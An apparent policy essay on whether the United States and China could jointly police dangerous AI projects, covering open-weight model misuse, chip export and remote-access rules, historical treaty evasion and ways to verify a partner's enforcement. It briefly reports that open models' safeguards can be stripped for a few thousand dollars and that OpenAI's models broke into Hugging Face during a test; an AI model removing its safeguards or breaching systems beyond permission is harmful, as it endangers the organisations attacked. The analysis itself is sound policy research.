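A government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, though it can seize a shipment of chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

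On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the fullest American case against Chinese open models in a joint report. The report reflects the views of two Republican chairmen in Congress, not a decision by the administration. The committees accuse Chinese developers of theft for using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. They also warn that American businesses could become dependent on cheap Chinese models, which could be as hard to remove as Huawei's network equipment was. Joint policing would address only their third complaint, misuse, such as a cyberattack by criminals running a downloaded model.

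The evidence of misuse is substantial but incomplete. In September an American AI developer that the committees do not name reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as an early version of Mythos. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its finding deserves some caution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, which is a weaker claim because it compares the model only with other open ones. The committees add that anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

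They also cite a wave of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. If those reports are right, criminals already use Chinese open models against major targets. But the case doesn't show that the attack would have failed with a different model.

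Beijing has several reasons to want Chinese companies to keep releasing open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China has far less computing power than the United States, so its companies publish their models and benefit when developers elsewhere improve them. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body whose main attraction is access to models. It promises to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries.

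People who call open models a public good may also want the influence that comes with them. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, describes open models as a "digital public good" and expects the countries that adopt them to accept Chinese technical standards as well. Zhang is not an official, but the outcome he expects is close to what the House committees fear when they write about dependence.

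Washington supports American open models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised the "geostrategic value" of open models, and the House committees' first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to the Chinese ones. Both governments want more open models of their own, and a joint rule against all powerful open releases would restrict these too.

The American measures so far deal mainly with theft and dependence. In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's AI, and on 19 October it made the order public, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the ban covers services other companies built with DeepSeek but not private or personal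 use. Washington also sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, but neither the ban nor the sanctions would stop a criminal from downloading a model.

On 20 October, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry responded by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies, and urged it to lift the restrictions and make good use of the new AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The accusation is self-interested, but it has some basis. When Washington complains about misuse, lost market share and stolen technology all at once, Beijing has trouble telling which complaint is driving policy.

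### Beijing's own limits

Four days before that reply, Beijing had proposed its own controls. The commerce and science ministries want to add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, which covers technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.3 is a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

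China's proposed export controls overlap with what Washington says it wants, but most of them protect China's own secrets. They would ban exports of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne reported that open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that technology already public would be exempt.

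The registration requirement could matter more in the long run. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered within a week and won the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a commentary account affiliated with state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If registration covers each important release, officials will have a regular chance to refuse one.

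Some Chinese scholars want officials to use that kind of power, though their proposals are not law. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator, frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar whom Cheung and Wang cite, would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

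In the August analysis *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Stanford researcher Webster (2026) considers why Beijing had not yet blocked a release. Xi encouraged open source in a July speech to an AI conference, but also called for security and control. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the state already watches the internet closely. A serious cyber threat to China, or proof that a model had helped someone design a pathogen, might persuade officials to block a release. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans, being ahead, would probably run into new dangers first, so Beijing could watch what happened and block its own companies' next releases in time.

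That last reason is weakening, because a country that counts on being second has less warning as it catches up. Uren reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that even a six-month lag can no longer be assumed in cybersecurity.

### What testing could settle

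Some of the dispute is about facts. The two sides could test whether a given model helps a moderately skilled attacker do something that older tools would not allow, how easily its safeguards can be removed, and how much hardware it needs.

Testing might help settle how far hardware needs limit the misuse of open models. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip typically holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take 18 chips, slightly more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow outside monitored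 sites. This supports the engineer's point for the very largest models, but smaller ones need much less hardware, and a criminal group can rent or steal computing time.

Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, the safeguards on leading American models hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company instead ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and did in hours what would normally take days, as Uren describes. Whether a release helps attackers more than defenders is partly a factual question too, though a hard one.

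In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends sharing methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. This does not require much trust, since each side can run the tests itself, but it carries some risk because a good test for a dangerous ability can also show how to build that ability.

But the Zhipu engineer was talking about threats to China. A model that poses no threat to China could still be used to rob a bank in Seoul. American and Chinese testers might agree exactly on that risk, but their tests couldn't settle whether to accept it. The two governments might still disagree, since China gets much of the benefit of publishing such a model and foreigners bear much of the harm.

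### Four projects seen from each capital

One way to separate facts from interests is to ask what both governments would still disagree about if they accepted the same evidence about a project.

| Project | Who would want action | Who would resist | What they would still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group running a published Chinese model | Both, against the group | Beijing, if action reached the developer | Whether to restrict the next release |
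| Gulf state's data centre full of American chips | Beijing if it served American projects, Washington if it served Chinese ones | The host and whichever power benefited | Who may use the chips |
| Frontier project in Taiwan or Japan | Beijing | Washington | Who has the right to stop it |
| Russian or North Korean military project | Washington | Beijing | Whether stopping it is worth a quarrel with a partner |

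The criminal group is the easiest target. Both governments could share evidence, close its rented computing accounts and arrest its members, and Beijing would be especially willing if the group also attacked Chinese companies. Washington would then ask why the model was available. Beijing would probably answer that the criminal is responsible for the crime, and that the United States does not shut down its own software companies when hackers use their products. A cap on training compute would not help, because the group does not train large models.

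Each power would see the Gulf data centre as both a danger and an opportunity. Washington would have approved the chips, and American companies would profit from them. It would mainly fear that Chinese developers were renting the machines, which members of Congress want to restrict. Beijing might call the centre an extension of American power, but Chinese companies also want computing capacity abroad, and Beijing's draft export rules would make it easier for them to run their own centres there. If the host began a forbidden training run, Washington could threaten to withhold chips and support, but it would hesitate if it expected a Chinese supplier to take over the business. Inspectors might find out what the chips were computing, but each power would still prefer a centre that served its own side.

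The two governments would not agree that Taiwan is a third party. Beijing regards the island as part of China and would object to any arrangement that treated it as a separate state. It might also claim the right to act there alone. Washington, which sells Taiwan arms, would fear that a Chinese raid on a laboratory there would set a precedent for a wider attack. If American officials thought a Taiwanese AI project was dangerous, they would want to stop it quietly themselves, by restricting its chip supply and pressing the government in Taipei.

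Beijing is also suspicious of Japan's technology. In February 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese entities, including units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Kawasaki Heavy Industries. In a notice reproduced in NetEase's *商务部:将20家日本实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026) ("Commerce ministry places 20 Japanese entities on export control list"), the ministry accused them of helping to raise Japan's military strength and cited China's non-proliferation obligations among its reasons. Beijing is thus already using the language of joint policing against a country that the United States is bound by treaty to defend. Washington would probably see a Japanese frontier AI project as adding to its own side's strength, much as it came to see the Chinese bomb as a useful counterweight to Moscow.

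The roles reverse for a Russian or North Korean military project. Washington would want it stopped, and Beijing might privately agree that it was dangerous, just as Khrushchev probably disliked the prospect of a Chinese bomb. But Russia is China's most important strategic partner and has a large nuclear arsenal, so coercing it would be risky and perhaps impossible. Beijing has more leverage over North Korea, which depends heavily on Chinese trade, but it fears disorder on its border. China voted for UN sanctions after North Korean nuclear tests up to 2017, then joined Russia in vetoing further sanctions in 2022.

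Even a small interest can block cooperation. In the starting case, a power values joint enforcement (*R*) at 10 and holding back while its partner acts (*T*) at 7. Suppose Beijing would lose goodwill in Moscow worth 3 by helping to stop a Russian project. *R* then falls to 7, the same as *T*, and the trust threshold rises to 1. Beijing would gain nothing by helping, even if it were certain of American good faith.

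### Would a narrow common list be enough?

One reply is that the two governments could police only what both already fear, without agreeing about Taiwan or Russia. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest discussing three risks: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave open-source policy and chip exports out of the talks, because Beijing would see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its companies.

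The nuclear record offers some support for starting small. The United States and the Soviet Union acted together in 1977 to stop one nuclear test in South Africa. A list confined to criminals and terrorists would have a similar advantage, since neither Washington nor Beijing would have to coerce a friendly country. Working on that list together might also teach officials whom to call and whose evidence to believe.

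But MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange of good practice, not a list of projects to stop. They explicitly reject negotiating commitments for now and think red lines should wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Turning their list into an enforcement agreement would require the governments to address the subjects it leaves out. They could agree that nobody should use AI to make a pathogen, and then find that the most effective precaution was to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, or an American one from renting out chips without checking its customers.

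A narrow list would also leave out the projects that led Scher and colleagues to propose global enforcement. Only states and big companies can build the large data centres needed to train models far beyond today's best, and most of them have a powerful ally. Policing a list that excludes them could help protect banks and hospitals, but it could not enforce a freeze.

The overlap might still grow to include published models that help make weapons. If Beijing adopted something like Huang Li's ban on publishing such models, and Washington adopted a similar rule for American developers, neither would want a French or Emirati company to publish what its own companies could not. Each government would have accepted the rule for its own reasons, but both would then have commercial as well as safety motives to enforce it abroad.

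## Could one partner cheat through allies, clients or foreign sites?

Either partner could keep the agreement at home and cheat abroad. It could give a client state the chips, models or expertise to do what the agreement forbids, or it could move its own forbidden work to a country where its partner has no right to inspect. The client would run its own program and may continue it even if its patron changes its mind. An offshore site would remain under the control of the partner that set it up, and the host government may not know what happens there.

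Joint policing makes both suspicions worse, because each power helps decide which sites are inspected. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so either power could block an inspection of its own site or a client's. The treaty's technical staff would also pass everything they learned to both governments. That assures each government that nobody is keeping evidence from it, but a patron would also learn how much its partner knew about a client, perhaps in time to warn the client. And the draft only encourages members to help find dangerous AI work in countries outside the agreement, so a power could decline to investigate a friendly country without breaking any rule.

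### German schools on Soviet soil

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and denied it aircraft, armoured vehicles and submarines. The army evaded the ban by working in the Soviet Union, as the historian Ian Johnson describes in War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*. After the two countries restored relations in April 1922, their armies secretly agreed to cooperate. German firms moved banned production to Soviet factories. In 1925 the Soviet air force handed over an airfield at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres from Moscow, which became a German flying school. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and other staff lived there over the years, and all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes for testing. The Soviets got training and technology in return.

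The secret lasted about four years. In December 1926 the owner of Junkers, an aircraft maker that had lost heavily on a factory near Moscow, leaked details to members of the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story on 3 December. On 16 December the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described the armies' cooperation in parliament, according to The Weimar Republic's *December 1926*. *German Politics*, a cable from Berlin, describes cries of "traitor" and a walkout by the Nationalists. The government lost a confidence vote the next day and resigned, according to the Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926).

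The cooperation then grew. Lipetsk expanded in 1927, and a German tank school opened near Kazan in 1929, more than two years after the newspapers broke the story. Both schools ran until 1933, when Hitler no longer saw a need to hide rearmament. The Allied commission that supervised German disarmament had no authority on Soviet territory. It reported in January 1927 that Germany had never disarmed or intended to, and it left Germany that month. Johnson says the Allies did not respond because the Americans were indifferent, the British tended to sympathise with Germany, and France could not act alone. He pieced together the detailed record much later from 23 archives in five countries, according to University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*.

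Germany was subject to the Versailles controls and did not help enforce them. A policing partner that set up a secret foreign site like Lipetsk would have the further advantage of a say in where inspectors went.

### Chinese help for Pakistan's bomb

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, said that in 1982 a Pakistani military aircraft flew home from Urumqi, in western China, with 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. He said China had also supplied a simple bomb design. The *Washington Post* published his account in November 2009. Khan wrote it while detained for selling nuclear technology abroad, and he had a motive to show that governments had been involved too. Pakistan called the report baseless.

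American intelligence had been much quicker than the newspapers. By June 1983 a State Department paper, since declassified, had concluded that China had helped Pakistan to produce material for nuclear weapons and possibly to design them. More evidence emerged after Libya gave up its nuclear program in December 2003 and handed over a bomb design, with some pages in Chinese, that it had bought from Khan's network.

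The early warning changed little. In January 1984 the Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, said at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. The next year the United States and China signed a civil nuclear agreement. The United States wanted both China and Pakistan on its side against the Soviet Union, whose army was in Afghanistan.

China did not join the NPT until 1992, so the transfer Khan described would not have broken the treaty. A smaller transfer in 1995 was closer to cheating. A Chinese state-owned company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. American newspapers reported the sale in February 1996. Washington imposed no sanctions, saying it had no evidence that China's leaders had approved the deal. Pakistan got the magnets whether Beijing had used the company as cover or had failed to control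 it. In May 1996 Beijing promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors.

### Foreign computing under suspicion

The AI sites that cause similar suspicion today are mostly ordinary businesses. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them in other countries. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that engineers from one Chinese company had travelled to Malaysia to train models on rented Nvidia servers. For years, such rentals did not violate American export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

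Courts have established some chip smuggling. In October 2025 the owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty in a case involving a network that, prosecutors said, shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The total number of chips smuggled is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Cases like the Texas one show that the trade exists and that Chinese buyers want the chips, but not that Beijing directs it.

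China also has foreign sites to worry about. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and American partners including OpenAI announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, designed to draw up to five gigawatts of power. The project is not secret, and there is no agreement yet for it to evade. But if the two countries did agree to limit AI training, China would want to know what the Americans were running there, and it would have to ask the Emirati government, which depends on the United States for both chips and protection.

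### The curbs of November 2026

On 16 November, Washington released an export rule aimed at rented computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that will give significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

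Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips could reach their treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 15 days. The American rule would therefore let Chinese companies rent enough computing power for runs that the treaty would forbid for everyone. The rule is meant to stop them from training the most advanced models, which takes far more computing power.

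The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters do not need these licences if the required reports are filed. Governments that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

The rule describes the danger in terms of what rented chips could be used for, such as developing weapons of mass destruction or cyber-espionage. This does not show that any particular customer has done these things. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier data centre deals were legal.

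The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Bessent heads the Treasury, so the department that offered Beijing cooperation on AI also helped write the new curbs.

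China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November. It accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

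The rule is a form of policing in third countries, but the United States wrote it alone and aimed it at China. An American company can fill a Malaysian data centre with chips and report only to Washington, while a Malaysian company needs a licence for the same chips. If Washington kept this exemption for American companies under a joint agreement, Beijing could reasonably suspect it of protecting American sites from scrutiny.

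### Is AI easier to move abroad than weapons?

Big data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues expect that anyone looking could find a site with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. But by their figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level of training in about 12 days. A site that might go undetected could therefore break the treaty, though it would be far too small to match the leading American or Chinese laboratories.

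Finding a data centre also reveals less about who is using it, and for what, than finding the airfield at Lipetsk did. German pilots had to live beside the runway, and their aircraft were easy to recognise. Engineers can operate a rented data centre from another continent, and a forbidden training run looks much like permitted work from outside. The trained model is a file that can be sent home over a network, whereas the uranium in Khan's account needed a plane.

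Because AI models can be copied, there is also less difference between arming a client and working offshore. If a Chinese client in Southeast Asia trained a forbidden model, China could have a copy the same day, and the United States could get one just as quickly from a client in the Gulf. The other partner would have to worry about the model in both the client's country and its patron's, whoever had ordered the work. Pakistan's nuclear weapons, by contrast, stayed in Pakistan and did not add to China's arsenal.

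Exposure is less useful when cheating is quick. The Junkers leak took about four years and American suspicions about Pakistan took about one, but a training run may last only weeks or months. But rented computing leaves commercial records. Landlords, chip suppliers and power companies all know something about the customer, and some of them may fall out with it, as Junkers did with the German army.

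### Registers, liability and inspections

One remedy is a shared register of large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues would give each member 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and their connections. Members would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Failing to declare a cluster would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what the chips were computing.

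The proposed list does not name the customers, whose identity is what a suspicious partner would most want to know about a data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi. Scher and colleagues would check use separately, through on-site inspectors and declarations of what the chips are running. The November rule requires data centres and chip suppliers to investigate who owns their customers, but only for Washington's use. A register that both powers could trust would have to name the customers as well as list the chips, and cover American companies abroad on the same terms as Chinese ones.

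Another proposal is to hold each power liable for its clients. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids members to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research. The ban is meant to make each government responsible for its part when, for example, a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The two powers could go further and agree that a patron must stop a client's violation by a deadline or be treated as the violator. That would remove the excuse Beijing had in the ring magnets case, because nobody would have to prove what its leaders knew.

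But strict liability punishes a patron for things it cannot control. Khan's network sold Libya a design that apparently came from China, and there is no sign that Beijing approved. An American administration would be equally unwilling to answer for everything an Emirati company did with American chips. Strict liability also works only if the accuser is willing to press the claim, and Washington was not willing in the 1980s, when it needed China and Pakistan.

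Inspection rights in third countries would address the weakness that Lipetsk exposed, but only if the host country's patron could not block them. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but make them easier to block. The convention allows an inspection requested by one member to go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, whereas their draft requires the whole council to agree. On a council of two, the convention's rule would let either power start an inspection alone. Requesting one might still be too provocative, since no state did so in the convention's first 25 years.

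A veto would do damage even in honest hands. Suppose Washington puts the chance of Beijing's good faith at 0.7, and Beijing then blocks an inspection of a client's data centre. An honest Beijing might do that three times in ten, to protect the client's secrets, and a dishonest one nine times in ten. After the refusal, the chance of good faith falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.44,$$

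which is below the trust threshold of 0.57 in the starting case. The numbers are invented, but a power that wanted to keep its partner's trust would have good reason to give up the veto, at least for a fixed number of inspections a year.

Inspectors would still need the host country's permission. A state outside the agreement has no obligation to admit them, just as the Soviet Union had none to admit the Versailles inspectors. Chip sales are probably the most practical lever, since a supplier can make access for inspectors a condition of delivery. But if each power inspected only the chips its own companies had sold, it would be checking its own clients. Washington would therefore have to let Chinese inspectors into Gulf data centres full of American chips, and Beijing would have to admit Americans to sites that ran on Huawei's, although inspectors might learn secrets at both.

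## How can a state tell whether its partner is really enforcing?

Checking how much effort a partner puts into policing other countries is harder than checking whether it is restraining itself. Inspectors who got into a data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi could find out what its chips were doing, but not how hard the United States or China had tried to stop the work before the inspectors arrived.

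Enforcement effort is harder to observe than a breach of a limit on training, which requires chips, a building and a great deal of electricity. Effort includes how carefully customs officers search, which cases prosecutors take up and what an ambassador tells a friendly government in private. A government that does less than it promised leaves hardly any evidence, because a search that never took place leaves nothing to photograph. Its partner cannot judge by results alone either, because those also depend on how many offenders try and how well they hide.

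### What inspectors could check

Most recent technical work is about verifying that states restrain their own AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews and spying. Governments could start using these three fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

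All this works best at sites the inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to need less computation. They cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. In its sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres have distinctive cooling towers, but one with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A state could disguise a larger data centre as an ordinary industrial building, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers easier than putting it under the sea.

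Research is even harder to find because it can require few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This is a large omission, because many of the technical measures depend on that enforcement. Scher and colleagues, for instance, expect national intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to find most of the world's existing chips. If one country's agencies don't search hard, the shared register will be incomplete, and the other country may not know.

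### Why seizures are a poor guide

If a partner reports that it stopped 40 illegal shipments of AI chips last year, it could be either diligent or lax about enforcement.

| | Attempts | Share stopped | Seizures | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent partner | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Lax partner | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

The lax partner faces more attempts because smugglers have learned that most shipments get through. Only the number that get through distinguishes the two partners, and nobody counts those shipments well. Changes in the number of seizures are just as hard to interpret. If the diligent partner deterred most smugglers and only ten tried, it would seize eight shipments and appear to have stopped enforcing.

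Manufacturers know how many chips they have made, which gives enforcers one advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest could also be traced, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But enforcers cannot tell from a missing chip whose customs service let it through, and nobody can count copied model weights this way.

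A power can also learn from the leaks that happen to come to light. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is as likely to be diligent as lax. Each year, the chance of a visible leak is 0.2 if Beijing is diligent and 0.6 if it is lax. After one leak, the probability that Beijing is diligent falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25.$$

A quiet year would instead raise Beijing's trust to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. In this example, a leak changes that trust more than a quiet year does. After a leak, Beijing would need two quiet years in a row to reach 0.57, the trust threshold in the starting case.

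A lax partner can also hide its leaks. If a lax Beijing could hide enough of them to cut the chance of a visible leak from 0.6 to 0.3, a visible leak would lower Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is enforcing only to 0.4, and a year without one would raise it only to 0.53. Waiting for leaks is also dangerous with AI, because the first one discovered might be a finished model.

### Partners with a reason to hold back

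Economists call this problem moral hazard. One party relies on another that has a reason to slack and whose effort it cannot see. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2010) models a government that leaves a local ruler to prevent trouble such as riots or terrorism, much as Rome did with the client states on its borders. The government sees only whether trouble breaks out, which sometimes happens even when the ruler tries hard, so it cannot tell negligence from bad luck.

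In the best arrangement the government and the ruler can sustain, periods of cooperation alternate with periods of punishment. The ruler works hard to prevent outbreaks of disorder because the government may respond to one by sending soldiers. When it does, it intervenes for a while with more force than it needs to restore order, even though this also hurts the government. A ruler who follows the arrangement has been working hard all along, but the government still intervenes because the ruler would stop trying if it let the outbreak pass.

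The United States and China would each be both the government and the ruler in this model, and neither could send soldiers to punish the other. But they could suspend part of their cooperation for a fixed time, for example by withholding intelligence for six months. The time limit would matter because a rule that ended the partnership at the first leak would probably destroy an honest one. If the chance of a visible leak is 0.2 each year, even a diligent partner has an 89 per cent chance of at least one within ten years. Padró i Miquel and Yared also find that punishment becomes more likely when effort is more burdensome for the ruler. If that carries over, the two powers should expect most of their quarrels to be about clients, which are the most burdensome third parties to police.

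Some partners have a further reason to hold back, because they benefit from the problem they are supposed to solve. *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) models a government that receives American military aid to fight terrorists on its territory. The government loses the aid once the terrorists are gone, so it has little reason to defeat them. Washington may keep paying anyway, because the aid discourages the government from making a deal with the terrorists. Such a partner will solve the problem only if the problem does it more harm each year than the reward is worth.

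A fair amount of evidence supports this. Using data from 1997 to 2006, Bapat found that American military aid lengthened the survival of terrorist groups in recipient countries by 59 per cent. Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, studied a longer period and found the same pattern for British, French and German aid. They calculated that an average amount of American aid lengthened a group's life by about 35 per cent on one estimate and 92 per cent on another. Aid from other donors partly offset the effect, perhaps because it depended less on the terrorists' survival.

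The size of the effect is uncertain. Terrorist groups that are hard to defeat probably attract more aid, which would produce the same pattern without anyone shirking. Kim and colleagues tried to correct for this by using changes in aid caused by changes in the donor's total government spending. But that spending is the same for every recipient in a given year, so the method has trouble separating the effect of aid from the effect of anything else that changed over the same period. Their main data also contain only about 69 collapses of terrorist groups. *Paying Them to Hate US* (2020), which covers 173 countries from 1968 to 2014, found that more American military aid led to more anti-American terrorism. That fits Bapat's argument, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the aid makes people resent the United States.

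Whether a partner really enforces seems to depend largely on what else it fears. *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (Boutton, 2015) finds that American aid is associated with more anti-American terrorism when the recipient has a foreign rival or a dictator who rules through personal patronage. Pakistan, for example, may have tolerated militants as insurance against the United States leaving it to face India alone. A Yemeni official called al-Qaeda's attempts to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010 "a blessing for us" because they had alarmed the West. By contrast, democratic Indonesia, which also received American help, had almost eliminated the threat of transnational terrorism on its territory. Boutton advises donors to reward effort after the fact instead of paying according to the size of the threat, which is sensible but requires a way to measure effort.

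A similar incentive could arise between Washington and Beijing, even though neither would give the other military aid. If Washington eased its chip controls for as long as Beijing helped to hunt illegal AI projects, Beijing would do best if there were always a few small ones left to close. The incentive would be much weaker if Beijing feared the projects itself, since a laboratory that might lose control of an AI system is more dangerous to leave in place than a militia. Washington could also avoid the problem by easing the controls for a fixed number of years, whether or not any projects remained.

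### Ways of measuring effort

The two powers could look for effort in at least five ways, and none is reliable alone.

| Method | What it measures | How a partner could game it | What it might look like for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting inputs | Staff, budgets, laws, raids | Hire inspectors and give them nothing important to do | Figures for export-control officers and shipments opened |
| Planted test cases | Share of known violations the partner catches | Find out which cases are tests | A front company tries to rent more chips than the rules allow |
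| Joint teams | How the partner handles the cases they see | Keep awkward cases away from them | Officers from both countries review chip-smuggling files |
| Peer review | Whether laws exist and whether outside experts think they work | Prepare for the visit and relax afterwards | Assessors from other countries rate both powers |
| Independent intelligence | Some leaks, and some of what the partner does in private | Hide better, or plant false evidence | Agencies trace missing chips and intercept messages to clients |

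Inputs are the easiest to count and probably the least informative, as the fight against money laundering shows. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that includes the United States and China, sets anti-money-laundering standards, and countries review one another against them. Reviewers rate a country's laws separately from how well they work. By 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, according to FATF (2022). But of the 120 countries reviewed, only 10 per cent supervised banks and other businesses effectively. About half had adequate laws to reveal who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent applied them well. That weakness would matter for chips too, because smugglers can buy them through shell companies.

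FATF blames a "tick box" approach, in which governments pass laws but pay little attention to results. It partly credits its own reviews for the better laws, which is plausible, though FATF has an interest in thinking so. In the current round of reviews, each country gets a list of recommended actions with deadlines (FATF 2026).

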